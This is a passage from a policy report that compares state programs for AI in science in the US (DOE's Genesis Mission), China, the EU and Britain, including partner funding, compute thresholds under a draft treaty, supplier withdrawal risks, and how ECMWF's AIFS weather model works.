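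Leeman and colleagues then examined the X-ray data by hand in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. In many cases it had probably made known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the automatic analysis assumed. The robots had worked well, but the software had misinterpreted the results. A system that learns from its own misinterpretations will carry the mistake into the next round.

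Genesis itself has mostly goals so far. The Department of Energy (DOE) hopes to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and to cut the development of new materials from decades to months. The timetable partly explains the lack of results. DOE selected the first teams in July, and the small awards run for nine months. After about six months, DOE decides whether a team may compete for a larger award, and at the end of the nine months each team must provide a "quantitative assessment" of whether AI has helped. If DOE publishes those assessments, including the failures, 2027 should bring the first real evidence about the program.

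### What the companies contribute

In December 2025, soon after the order, DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The agreements were closer to statements of intent than to purchases. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it "seeks to provide" researchers with its Claude models and a team of engineers who could build agents for DOE's most important problems.

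In July, the Department of Energy (2026) put partner commitments at more than $800 million in computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The total stood at $2.5 billion in late November, so the July and October figures must largely overlap.

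The nominal value of the companies' contributions is about three times what DOE awarded in the mission's first year. This overstates what the companies are giving, because credits with a list price of $1 million cost much less than that to supply, and a laboratory can't spend them on salaries. The credits can also work as marketing, since a research group that builds its software around one supplier's chips or models will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. They are still useful to small teams, whose awards of $500,000 to $750,000 would not buy much computing.

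The awards also push scientists to work with companies. Wilkinson notes that DOE required large teams to include a private partner and encouraged small teams to include one. Although universities lead most of the July projects, more companies than universities or laboratories take part in them.

### Frontier models inside the laboratories

Laboratory staff were using commercial frontier models before Genesis existed. In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, extended access to Claude to its whole workforce of about 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. A month later Los Alamos, the other main weapons design laboratory, began running OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado, which it had moved to a classified network (NNSA, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025)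 identifies the model as o3 and says researchers at all the NNSA laboratories share Venado.

The technical difference between these two arrangements matters if a supplier leaves. Most customers of a frontier company send their questions to a data centre that runs the model and never hold the weights, so the supplier can end the service in minutes. On Venado, the model runs on the government's own chips, so the weights must be there too. OpenAI could not simply switch that copy off from outside, although it could stop supplying newer ones. OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, and a laboratory that kept its old copy would fall further behind with every release.

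An example of withdrawal came in late February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was then available across Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE had begun reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The dispute also affected safety work, since NNSA and Anthropic had jointly built a tool to detect people using AI to seek knowledge about nuclear weapons.

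By June the Department of Energy listed more than 60 Genesis partners, but Anthropic was not among them. That month, Anthropic's newest models went offline altogether in a further clash with the White House. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) attributed the clash partly to personalities and partly to the government's struggle to keep up with the technology. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had lost access to a model they were using. By October, however, Anthropic was again among the companies contributing to Genesis.

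It is unclear how much laboratory research the order interrupted. The laboratories had other suppliers, which probably limited the disruption. This is the main reason to be careful about using the episode as a precedent, because a joint project that took over all frontier development could withdraw every frontier model at once, and scientists would have no other frontier supplier to move to.

Open-weight models give DOE some protection against that. In May 2026 DOE made the American company Reflection AI a model provider for the laboratories. A researcher who depends on a closed model may be unable to repeat an analysis after the company updates or retires the model, and can't examine the weights to find out why it gave a strange answer. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes the broader argument that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model," which is too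 strong, since scientists plainly do.

### General models against specialised ones

If general-purpose models could do all this work, separate domain models would be a waste of money, and a treaty that banned frontier AI but allowed scientific AI would be much less useful to scientists. General-purpose models are best suited to well-defined problems that a person can write down and solve with symbols, such as a calculation in theoretical physics.

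In much of laboratory science, by contrast, the input might be a million sensor readings and the output a prediction for every point in a plasma. A tokamak controller has to respond within thousandths of a second, whereas a reasoning model may take minutes to answer. A dollar per answer would be cheap if it saved a physicist a day of work, but far too expensive for screening ten million candidate molecules.

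Weather forecasting is the clearest case for specialised models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI forecasting model into daily operation in February 2025, and found that it outperformed the centre's physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%. The comparison did not include a chatbot, since a chatbot is not a sensible tool for calculating the weather directly. Similarly, a general-purpose agent that needs a protein structure will normally run AlphaFold or something like it.

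Whether specialised models outperform general ones is less settled in chemistry. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan et al., 2025) describes a language model with 24 billion weights, trained on about 640,000 chemistry problems. On tasks that involved designing molecules, it beat both human experts and the frontier models of the time. Those frontier models are now more than a year old and much weaker than current ones, so the lead may be gone. The chemistry model also relied on general training, because the team made it by training a general-purpose model further.

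General models seem likely to replace specialised language models, which answer questions about chemistry or physics in words. They are much less likely to replace specialised models that work directly on measurements, because those models have the advantage in data, speed and cost. General models will probably make them cheaper to build, since an agent can now write much of the training code. A laboratory without frontier models could still make a good plasma model, but it would need more people and time.

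### What would stop without commercial frontier models

A withdrawal would affect some parts of Genesis more than others. The supercomputers, simulations and instruments would keep running, and the datasets would remain. Fusion-FM, SYNAPS-I and the SPARC twin should also survive if their teams kept the chips. Many autonomous laboratories could continue with older statistical methods for choosing the next experiment, which work well when a scientist has already narrowed the problem to a few adjustable quantities.

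On the first day, staff would lose the assistants that thousands of them use for code, literature and data analysis. The agentic framework in the American Science Cloud would be affected most, because it is the part that needs a model able to plan a long task in an unfamiliar field. DOE could replace that model with Genesis-Science-1 or one of Reflection's models. The framework would still work, though probably less reliably and on simpler tasks, and the gap would grow if the joint project's own models kept improving.

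That fallback depends on how an agreement defines the models it removes. A rule against closed commercial models would not affect open-weight models, but a rule based on capability or training compute might also cover future versions of open-weight models. The laboratories would then have only the copies they already had.

Losing the companies as well as their models would be far more serious. AMD, Nvidia and Oracle are both investing in the new machines and supplying them, and without these companies there might be no Solstice. DOE would still have its older supercomputers, but the domain models would have to compete for time on them with weapons simulations and other American physics research.

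## China's state programs for AI in science

China's state laboratories already build on general-purpose models that Chinese companies release openly, so they would lose less than DOE's laboratories if American AI companies withdrew their models. But the Chinese laboratories lack advanced chips. Several bodies run overlapping programs under plans that the Communist Party approves, and China has no counterpart to the Genesis order, which put one department in charge. Local governments and companies pay for much of the work.

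### Who decides, who pays and what is binding

The Communist Party's Central Committee sets the direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into policy, and ministries, provinces and cities then write their own programs.

| Policy | Who decides | Who pays | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science program (2023) | Science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation | The state, mostly through research grants | The terms of each grant |
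| "AI Plus" policy (August 2025) | State Council, with the state planning commission coordinating | No budget of its own | Ministries and provinces must act on it, but science has no numerical target |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030 (March 2026) | Central Committee, then the national legislature | The central budget gives the plan's major projects priority | Targets for public services, the environment and security, none for scientific AI |
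| Major project on AI (2026 call) | The project's own office | The state pays at most a fifth | Technical targets for each project |

The science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, launched the 2023 program together. According to *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023), it covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy, as well as applied fields such as drug discovery and new materials. *China aims to move ahead in AI race* (Global Times, 2023) describes the program as a way to carry out the State Council's older national AI plan. *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026) traces the phrase "AI for Science" to E Weinan, a mathematician who taught at Princeton for 25 years and coined it in 2018, five years before the program.

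The National Natural Science Foundation of China's 2026 call offered fairly small grants, many of them for generative AI in fusion and biomanufacturing, according to the University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026).

Science comes first among the six areas of the AI Plus policy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) directs officials to speed up work on large scientific models, upgrade research facilities with AI and build open scientific datasets. It sets a target of 70% penetration by 2027 for AI agents and smart devices, but no numerical target for science. The policy was issued as "opinions", which in China are instructions to lower levels of government rather than statutes, so officials who ignore them risk their careers but not a lawsuit.

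China's legislature approved the five-year plan on 12 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes it as a framework that guides later policies on science, industry and trade. The passage on AI for science is a few lines long in the English translation published by WKO, the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber. In it, the government promises scientific language models, research platforms and datasets, but gives no quantities or dates. Another passage encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The plan therefore supports both scientific and general-purpose AI, and nothing in it suggests that Beijing would treat the two differently in a treaty.

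Cities often add detail to national plans. Beijing's plan for 2026–2028 has 18 tasks, including building autonomous laboratories, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research* (2026).

### The nearest counterpart to Genesis

The Chinese and American programs are probably not mainly replies to each other, since both governments had been moving in this direction for years. Some newspapers have still looked for a direct Chinese reply to Genesis. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presents a new AI agent system on SCNet, the national supercomputing network, as that reply. The system is meant to connect tools, data and computers that scientists now have to use separately. The same article describes Genesis as Washington's answer to AI Plus, which came out three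 months earlier.

A closer match is the National Science and Technology Major Project on New-Generation AI, which opened a call for proposals in June 2026. The office's guide for applicants, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, describes two-year projects, up to 43 in all:

- Up to 18 teams will build scientific agents for nine fields, including high-energy physics, crop breeding and drug design. The agents should propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results.
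- Ten teams, one per discipline, will write tools that clean scientific data and make it ready for training.
- Up to ten teams will collect new data from major research facilities, normally at least one petabyte a year each.
- Two teams will work on computing, one on storage and one on software that runs on at least three kinds of Chinese hardware.
- Three competing teams will build tools to catch invented citations and experiments that could not work.

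The components are much the same as the Genesis platform's, except that there is no funding to train a large new foundation model. Some of the targets are hard to take seriously. Each agent should complete at least 95% of the main tasks in its field, triple research efficiency, attract 30,000 users and produce five scientific breakthroughs. A team cannot promise breakthroughs on a schedule, so a target like this mostly encourages it to call lesser results breakthroughs.

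Applicants must find at least four yuan elsewhere for every yuan of central money. The guide gives no total budget, so the funding can't be compared with DOE's awards. Even a public total would be hard to interpret, since a university might count equipment it was going to buy anyway towards its share. China News Service's *科技部：体系化布局一批国家重大科技任务* (2026) reports that the science minister, Yin Hejun, described the same approach in September, saying that public money should act as a signal that draws in local governments and companies. Yin also listed "intelligent scientist systems" among the basic research tasks for the new plan period.

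The agents must connect to a central discovery system that a lead institution runs. The guide does not name the institution, but it uses the unusual abbreviation AGI4S ("AGI for Science"). Shanghai AI Laboratory had announced an "AGI4S Everest Plan" in March, with shared computing, a scientific database and automated experiments, as Li and Xu report in *上海AI实验室发布“AGI4S珠穆朗玛计划”*. The laboratory is a likely candidate, but this is an inference from the shared abbreviation.

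### The main builders

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs more than a hundred research institutes, is China's closest equivalent to DOE's laboratory system. Its family of AI models is called ScienceOne, or Panshi ("bedrock") in Chinese. According to Xinhua's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026), the July version is meant to break down barriers between general AI and the specialised abilities of each field. The academy built its first openly released versions by further training two Chinese general-purpose models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on scientific material.

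One early user is the Beijing Spectrometer, a particle detector that has collected data for 16 years. According to *China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research* (Li, 2026), the academy's agents are meant to make the detector's operation more autonomous. This would help because the detector produces far more data than its staff can easily examine, but the public evidence so far is mainly launch announcements.

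The Chinese Academy of Sciences' plan for 2026–2030 devotes a chapter to AI in research, as Lu (2026) reports in *中国科学院发布“十五五”规划*. Besides the model, the academy wants AI "scientist" systems, a data centre and a "capability map" showing what each of its groups can do. Its National Science Library and nearly 100 other institutions have also built the Aocang corpus, a new text collection for training AI, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026).

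Shanghai AI Laboratory makes the Intern models, including Intern-S1. In July its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a platform that lets a model propose experiments, run them on equipment in several places and learn from the results. China National Radio's *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* (2026) reports that a Tsinghua University group used the platform to improve a protein. After two rounds, the group's variant performed 77% better than the best one published in *Nature* and 50 times better than the natural protein. A laboratory result like this is more useful evidence than an exam score, but the report doesn't name the protein or explain how the group measured its performance.

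Zhou's reasons for building the platform matter more for a joint project than the protein does. Zhou thinks AI became good at programming because a computer can test code immediately, whereas experiments are slow and mostly fail. Zhou expects that a model that learned to cope with this would be more generally intelligent, and so regards science as the way past the limits of current AI as well as an application of it. Laboratory directors have an obvious interest in making this claim, but if Zhou is right, a treaty that banned AGI research and exempted AI for science would allow one route to AGI.

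Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou has taken a narrower and more international approach with GeoGPT, a language model that helps earth scientists search papers and extract data from them. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded the lab in 2017. GeoGPT grew out of an international geology program, and its developers built versions on Llama, from the American company Meta, as well as on Alibaba's Qwen. In 2024 some geologists worried that a version built on Qwen might inherit Chinese censorship.

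Some of the most practical work doesn't use language models. Goodrich cites a report that a state institute in Chengdu used AI-enhanced simulation to cut the time needed to prepare each plasma pulse on its tokamak from several days to half an hour.

### How Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1

The paper *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model with 241 billion weights that processes text, images and scientific formats such as molecular structures. The laboratory built it by joining Alibaba's Qwen3, a general language model with 235 billion weights, to its own image-processing network with six billion. It then trained the combined model further on five trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific sources.

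Like many recent models, Intern-S1 is a "mixture of experts". Its weights form many groups, and for each token the model uses only a few of them, about 28 billion weights in all. The training compute formula given earlier should therefore use 28 billion for N:

6 × (28 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens with 22 billion active weights, which works out to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. So the scientific stage was about 15% of the total training compute, and that total was less than a hundredth of the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty.

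The laboratory then trained Intern-S1 on more than 1,000 kinds of task at once using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Because a program can check a calculation exactly but not a free-form explanation, the laboratory combined several scoring methods in what it calls a Mixture-of-Rewards. The paper reports that this stage cost a tenth as much as publicly available methods.

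On ChemBench, a chemistry test, Intern-S1 scored about 83%, roughly level with the best closed models of mid-2025, while Qwen3 scored about 76%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Intern-S1 scored about 77%, several points behind those closed models. The gain over Qwen3 is decent evidence that extra scientific training helped, but it can't all be credited to the scientific data because the finished Qwen3 also had different reinforcement learning. As with the chemistry model discussed earlier, newer general-purpose models have probably surpassed these scores.

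In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, which has a trillion weights in 512 groups and uses eight groups, or about 22 billion weights, at a time, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Its size puts it at the FASST bill's threshold for frontier AI, but it falls far short when measured by compute. A developer would need to train a model with 22 billion active weights on more than 7,000 trillion tokens, about 200 times what Alibaba used for Qwen3, to reach 10^27 FLOP. A drafter who wanted to exclude models like this one would do better to set the threshold by compute than by weights.

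### The computing network and the chip shortage

China has many medium-sized computing centres in different provinces, and some stand idle while researchers elsewhere wait for computing time. The government wants to join them into a national computing network. The five-year plan provides for a platform that would monitor the centres' capacity and send jobs to them, with common standards for connecting the machines. The network builds on an older policy of placing data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheap.

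The network should suit most scientific work. A chemist who wants to screen a million molecules can split them among ten centres, because no calculation depends on another. Training one large model is harder to split, because the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step, and links between cities carry much less data than the cables inside a building. A hundred small centres therefore can't easily replace one large one for training, however good the scheduling software is.

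China's large AI data centres are still far behind the largest in the United States. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the biggest in China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A training run that took a month on Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger if both sites worked equally efficiently. The constraint is chips, since China has plenty of electricity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy.

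The chip shortage matters much less for scientific models. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could complete Intern-S1's additional pretraining in about ten days at full use, or perhaps a month in practice. Chip limits could therefore hold China back at the frontier while leaving most of its scientific AI intact. They still constrain scientific AI somewhat, because the laboratories start from general models that someone has to train, and agents that work on a problem for hours need many chips to run.

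Officials have pressed Chinese AI developers to use domestic hardware, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. This probably slows scientists down in the short run, because much scientific software is written for Nvidia chips and has to be rewritten. To reduce that work, the major project aims for a common programming framework that would let a team move its core code between Chinese chips by changing less than 5% of it.

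The general models may also be less independent than they look. USCC notes that several leading Chinese developers face accusations of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a joint project closed American frontier models to outside users, these developers would lose that source of training data, which would eventually weaken the scientific models built on their work.

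### What China shares and what it keeps

Intern-S1's open weights are the strongest evidence that this work is not purely national, since foreign scientists can use the model without telling its makers. The AI Plus policy calls AI an international public good and supports open-source projects, in line with China's proposals for international AI bodies.

Foreign scientists who work for institutions in mainland China may lead work under the major project, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). Chinese and foreign researchers also still publish together. Goodrich describes a January 2026 study by a team from the University of Chicago and a national research centre in Beijing, which found that heavy use of AI made scientific papers less original. Such papers are evidence of normal academic contact,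 but they don't give the foreign authors any say over Chinese laboratories or computers.

China restricts the transfer of data abroad. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the state can designate "important data" whose leak might harm national security or the economy, and anyone sending it abroad must first pass a government security assessment. Rules from March 2024 exempt data produced in academic cooperation if it contains neither important data nor personal information, which covers much of the data in physics and astronomy. Medical research is harder to share because foreign organisations may not collect Chinese human genetic material themselves and must work through a Chinese partner, under state supervision.

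Since 2018, the State Council has also required authors to deposit state-funded data with their own institution before submitting it to a foreign journal. The same rules restrict the release of data that involves state secrets. The new five-year plan promises a system for the "secure and orderly" movement of research data across borders, so the details may change. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences sets priorities for sci-tech breakthroughs* (2026) reports that the academy plans to integrate data more closely while strengthening its security.

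On balance, China shares its finished models but keeps control of the data and facilities used to make them. A foreign laboratory can have the weights of Intern-S1, but not the petabytes of data that the major project will collect, the facilities that produce that data, or a vote on how either is used. China loses little by sharing a model, since it can still use the model itself, and sharing makes foreign scientists more likely to build on Chinese tools. Open release is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would place its laboratories under joint control. The drive for domestic chips is evidence against it, because the drive is meant to prevent any foreign government from stopping the work.

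### What outsiders cannot see

Public sources don't give a total for Chinese spending on scientific AI. They also don't show how much of the required matching money is new or how many foreign chips the state laboratories still use. Most accounts of the academy's and Shanghai's systems come from state media or the developers themselves. Outsiders can test the models with open weights, but they can't easily check whether an agent has made a team at a closed facility three times as efficient.

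Military laboratories are the largest gap in the available information. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and unmanned systems, but we can infer little from this about the AI that weapons scientists use. The major project's stated aims include wider use of AI in national defence. Its call for proposals covers only "public projects", which suggests that there may be others. Foreigners are allowed to lead the public projects, which makes it more likely that sensitive work happens elsewhere.

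The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, has the same reasons as Los Alamos to want AI on a classified computer. Los Alamos needed OpenAI's agreement, but the Chinese academy could download DeepSeek, Qwen or Intern-S1 and copy the model onto a closed network without a contract. No supplier would then have a record that a treaty inspector could examine.

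## European programs: pooled science, national machines

European governments share more of their scientific AI than China does. Twenty-three of them jointly run a weather centre with one of the world's best AI forecasting models, and they co-own some of their largest supercomputers with the European Union. Each government still keeps its own research budget, defence laboratories and control over its most sensitive data. The EU's newest program, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), is meant to extend this sharing to AI for science in general, but so far it is small and slow.

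### What RAISE is

RAISE comes from the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). The Commission puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. It also notes that European researchers led the world in scientific papers using AI until 2017, but China and the United States have since overtaken them. The strategy aims to address problems including fragmented research, difficulty in getting computing time and data, and worldwide competition for talent.

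RAISE is a "virtual institute", with no building, computer or researchers of its own. It aims to improve AI itself ("science for AI") and to get scientists in other fields to use it ("AI in science"). It works mainly through networks of laboratories. A group in materials science, for example, applies for an EU grant, agrees on a research agenda, and shares data, models and doctoral students.

A secretariat funded by an EU grant coordinates the pilot, and an academic board is to advise it. Under the strategy, member states and companies are to have a say, but the permanent structure will be decided later. RAISE can't give orders to national laboratories. National governments provide about 90% of public research funding in the Union, so the Commission mostly has to coordinate by offering extra money to those who cooperate.

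The pilot's grants come to about €107 million:

- €32 million for automated laboratories
- €30 million for doctoral training
- €28 million for networks in materials science, agriculture and environmental science
- €17 million for basic research on AI

The first three figures are from Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025), and the fourth is from Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, a guide to EU research calls. A further €30 million for scientific foundation models seems to come from a separate budget line. DOE awarded several times as much in the first year of Genesis, though the comparison slightly overstates the US lead because it leaves out what European governments spend at home.

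The largest sum is up to €600 million to reserve computing time for scientists in planned "AI gigafactories", very large AI data centres with public and private owners. If an hour on one advanced chip costs €2, the money would buy the use of about 34,000 chips for a year. At full speed, those chips would perform roughly 10^27 operations in that time, which is the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. In practice, even a single model trained with the whole sum would probably fall short of the threshold, and scientists will divide the money among many projects.

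### What it had funded by late 2026

A year after its launch, RAISE had made more progress in selecting proposals than in producing research. Four consortia applied to become the pilot for basic AI research, which the call describes as a distributed "European AI Institute". According to Ideal-ist, two failed on formal grounds, two passed the quality threshold, and one won. Ideal-ist expects the grant agreement by mid-December 2026. Few consortia could have applied, because the call asked for a team of Europe's leading AI institutes.

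Applications for the thematic networks closed on 21 April, according to HaDEA's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* (2025). The European Commission's *Horizon Europe* work programme schedules the automated-laboratory calls for 2027. Teams are to add at least partial autonomy, under human supervision, to laboratories that already have robots. Under the strategy, the academic advisory board was due at the end of 2025, but the Commission was still taking applications the following summer, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

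In October 2026 RAISE opened a website that gathers information about data, computing and expertise (EGI, *RAISE Hub*, 2026). The Commission also invited companies and foundations to offer models, computing and data to scientists. The first to pledge included Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). RAISE therefore relies partly on private AI companies, as Genesis does.

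Critics had predicted most of this. At the launch, the investor Nathan Benaich told Science|Business that after three sessions on RAISE, "I still have no idea what it is in concrete terms". Others warned that money from the 2026–27 calls might not reach laboratories until 2028 or 2029. The basic research grant looks likely to arrive sooner, but funding for the automated laboratories may not.

### The next research budget

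The Commission wants to expand RAISE under the EU budget for 2028–2034. It has proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe research program, nearly double the current €93.5 billion. It also aims to raise the program's annual AI spending to over €3 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. Member states and the European Parliament must agree on the budget, and they usually cut the Commission's proposal.

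The proposal includes a "moonshot" on next-generation AI that could bring RAISE closer to frontier work. At the launch, a Commission official described it as going beyond large language models to physics-based or science-based AI. If such a method worked, it might have uses far outside science. For now, the funding is tiny by frontier standards. A separate call for an "EU Frontier AI Initiative", listed in Euresearch's *Topic Preview* (2026), offers €15 million for methods of scaling up high-performance models.

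In September 2026, a group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe hold 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, Stanciuc (2026) reported in The Next Web. This would mean at least tripling Europe's share of a world total that is itself growing fast. RAISE could contribute little to this target because it buys time on computers rather than building them.

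### How EuroHPC divides a supercomputer

The computers come from EuroHPC, a joint body that the EU and more than 30 countries use to buy supercomputers. Its basic rule is that whoever pays gets time in proportion:

share of computing time = contribution ÷ total cost of buying and running the machine

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is the largest example. It opened in September 2025 and became the first European computer to perform 10^18 high-precision operations a second. It cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Half of JUPITER's time therefore goes to projects that EuroHPC selects from across Europe, and Germany allocates the other half. A consortium of about ten countries splits the national half of LUMI, a machine in Finland,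 according to how much each country contributed.

EuroHPC legally owns JUPITER, but Jülich's staff run it. EuroHPC may transfer the machine to Jülich after about five years. Joint ownership of this kind determines who may use a computer in normal times, but it would be weak protection in a crisis, because the host country has the building, the electricity supply and the people with the passwords.

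JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second in AI training. At full use, it would take about 16 months to perform 10^27 operations, though in practice it would probably take three years or more. A government that seized it could train a respectable general-purpose model but would struggle to catch up with frontier models. European teams already train general language models on EuroHPC machines.

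Researchers normally compete for the EU's share of computing time, with outside experts ranking their applications. The European Commission's strategy describes a newer route for AI in science that lets selected EU-funded projects skip the second review and go ahead of other requests. Researchers in countries that have joined the EU's research or digital programs can apply too. Britain joined the research side of EuroHPC in 2024, and Swiss institutions can take part in Horizon Europe. Universities in the United States and China have no comparable right to apply, although their scientists may work with a European team that has won time.

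EuroHPC is also adding "AI factories", which combine AI-optimised supercomputers with staff who help users prepare data and train models. Many of these factories specialise in particular sciences. Gigafactories would be far larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU opened a call for seven in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That many chips could reach the threshold in well under a year, so exempting gigafactories from an agreement because scientists use them would leave a significant gap.

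### National programs in Germany and Britain

The Helmholtz Association, which runs 18 German research centres, started its Foundation Model Initiative in 2024 with about €23 million for the first projects. One, HClimRep, is building a climate model that covers the atmosphere, the ocean and sea ice. Another is training a model on three-dimensional medical scans, and that model could help doctors find tumours. Helmholtz intends to publish the models, but its own centres choose the projects and the money comes from a German budget. The climate team can use JUPITER, so a national program runs on a supercomputer that the EU half funded. This seems to be the normal pattern in Europe, and it is one reason "EU" and "national" scientific AI are hard to separate.

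Britain has a fuller national program because it left the European Union. Its AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025 with up to £137 million in funding, concentrates on engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. The strategy's first mission is to speed up drug discovery so that by 2030 a candidate drug can be ready for trials within 100 days. That target covers laboratory work but not the trials, which take years and which AI will shorten much less.

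The government also paid about £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same kind as JUPITER's. Running at full capacity, it would take about six years to perform 10^27 operations. British researchers apply for time through a national scheme, and the government has promised priority to its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. A joint project would presumably want that testing to continue, so an exemption for national AI computers would have to cover safety research as well as science.

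Britain rejoined Horizon Europe in 2024, so its scientists can apply for European funding and computing while the government builds its own machines.

### A shared weather model

The best European example of pooled AI is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). European governments set it up in 1975 as an independent organisation, and it is not part of the EU. Its headquarters are in England and its supercomputers are in Bologna. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), mentioned earlier, went into daily operation in February 2025.

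A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of physics for each box, a few minutes of weather at a time. AIFS has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. A forecast works like this:

1. The model receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago at about 540,000 points, some 31 kilometres apart. For each point it has the wind, temperature, humidity and related quantities at 13 heights, plus surface conditions.
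2. An encoder condenses this onto a coarser grid of about 40,000 points, which makes the next step affordable.
3. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, updates each point using information from the region around it. It does this 16 times.
4. A decoder returns the result to the fine grid as a prediction for six hours ahead.
5. The model takes its own prediction as the new input and repeats the process. Forty rounds give a ten-day forecast, in a few minutes on one chip.

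ECMWF trained the model on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather, then on more recent data from its daily operations. At first the model predicted a single step. Later it had to predict up to three days from its own output, because small errors otherwise grow from one round to the next. Training made it minimise the squared error

L = Σ aᵢ wᵥ (predictedᵢᵥ − actualᵢᵥ)²

where aᵢ is the area around point i and wᵥ is the importance of variable v.

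Squared error has a well-known drawback. If a place has an equal chance of 0 or 10 millimetres of rain, the forecast that minimises the expected error is 5 millimetres, which is the one amount that won't fall. Over several days this smooths out storms and weakens extremes. In July 2025 ECMWF therefore added a version that produces an ensemble, a set of about 50 different forecasts. Its training uses a form of the continuous ranked probability score, which for M forecasts x₁ … x_M and an outcome y is

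CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

A lower score is better. The first term raises the score as the forecasts get further from what happened, and the second lowers it as they get further from each other. In the rain example, two forecasts of 5 millimetres score 5 whatever happens, whereas one forecast of 0 and one of 10 score 0. The score therefore favours showing both possibilities over averaging them.

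AIFS's lead of up to 20% over the physics-based model extends to the tracks of tropical cyclones. The result is convincing because ECMWF ran both systems on the same days and has no commercial reason to favour the AI over its own physics-based forecast. AIFS does less well at predicting a cyclone's strength, partly because of the smoothing and partly because the physics model uses a much finer grid of about nine kilometres. ECMWF still has to run both, because AIFS starts its forecasts from the output of a system that uses the physics model to combine satellite and ground observations. Most of AIFS's training data also came from an older version of that system.

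Training took about a week on 64 chips and used at most about 10^22 operations. This is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in Forethought's draft, so a treaty with a compute limit anywhere near that level would not restrict the training run.

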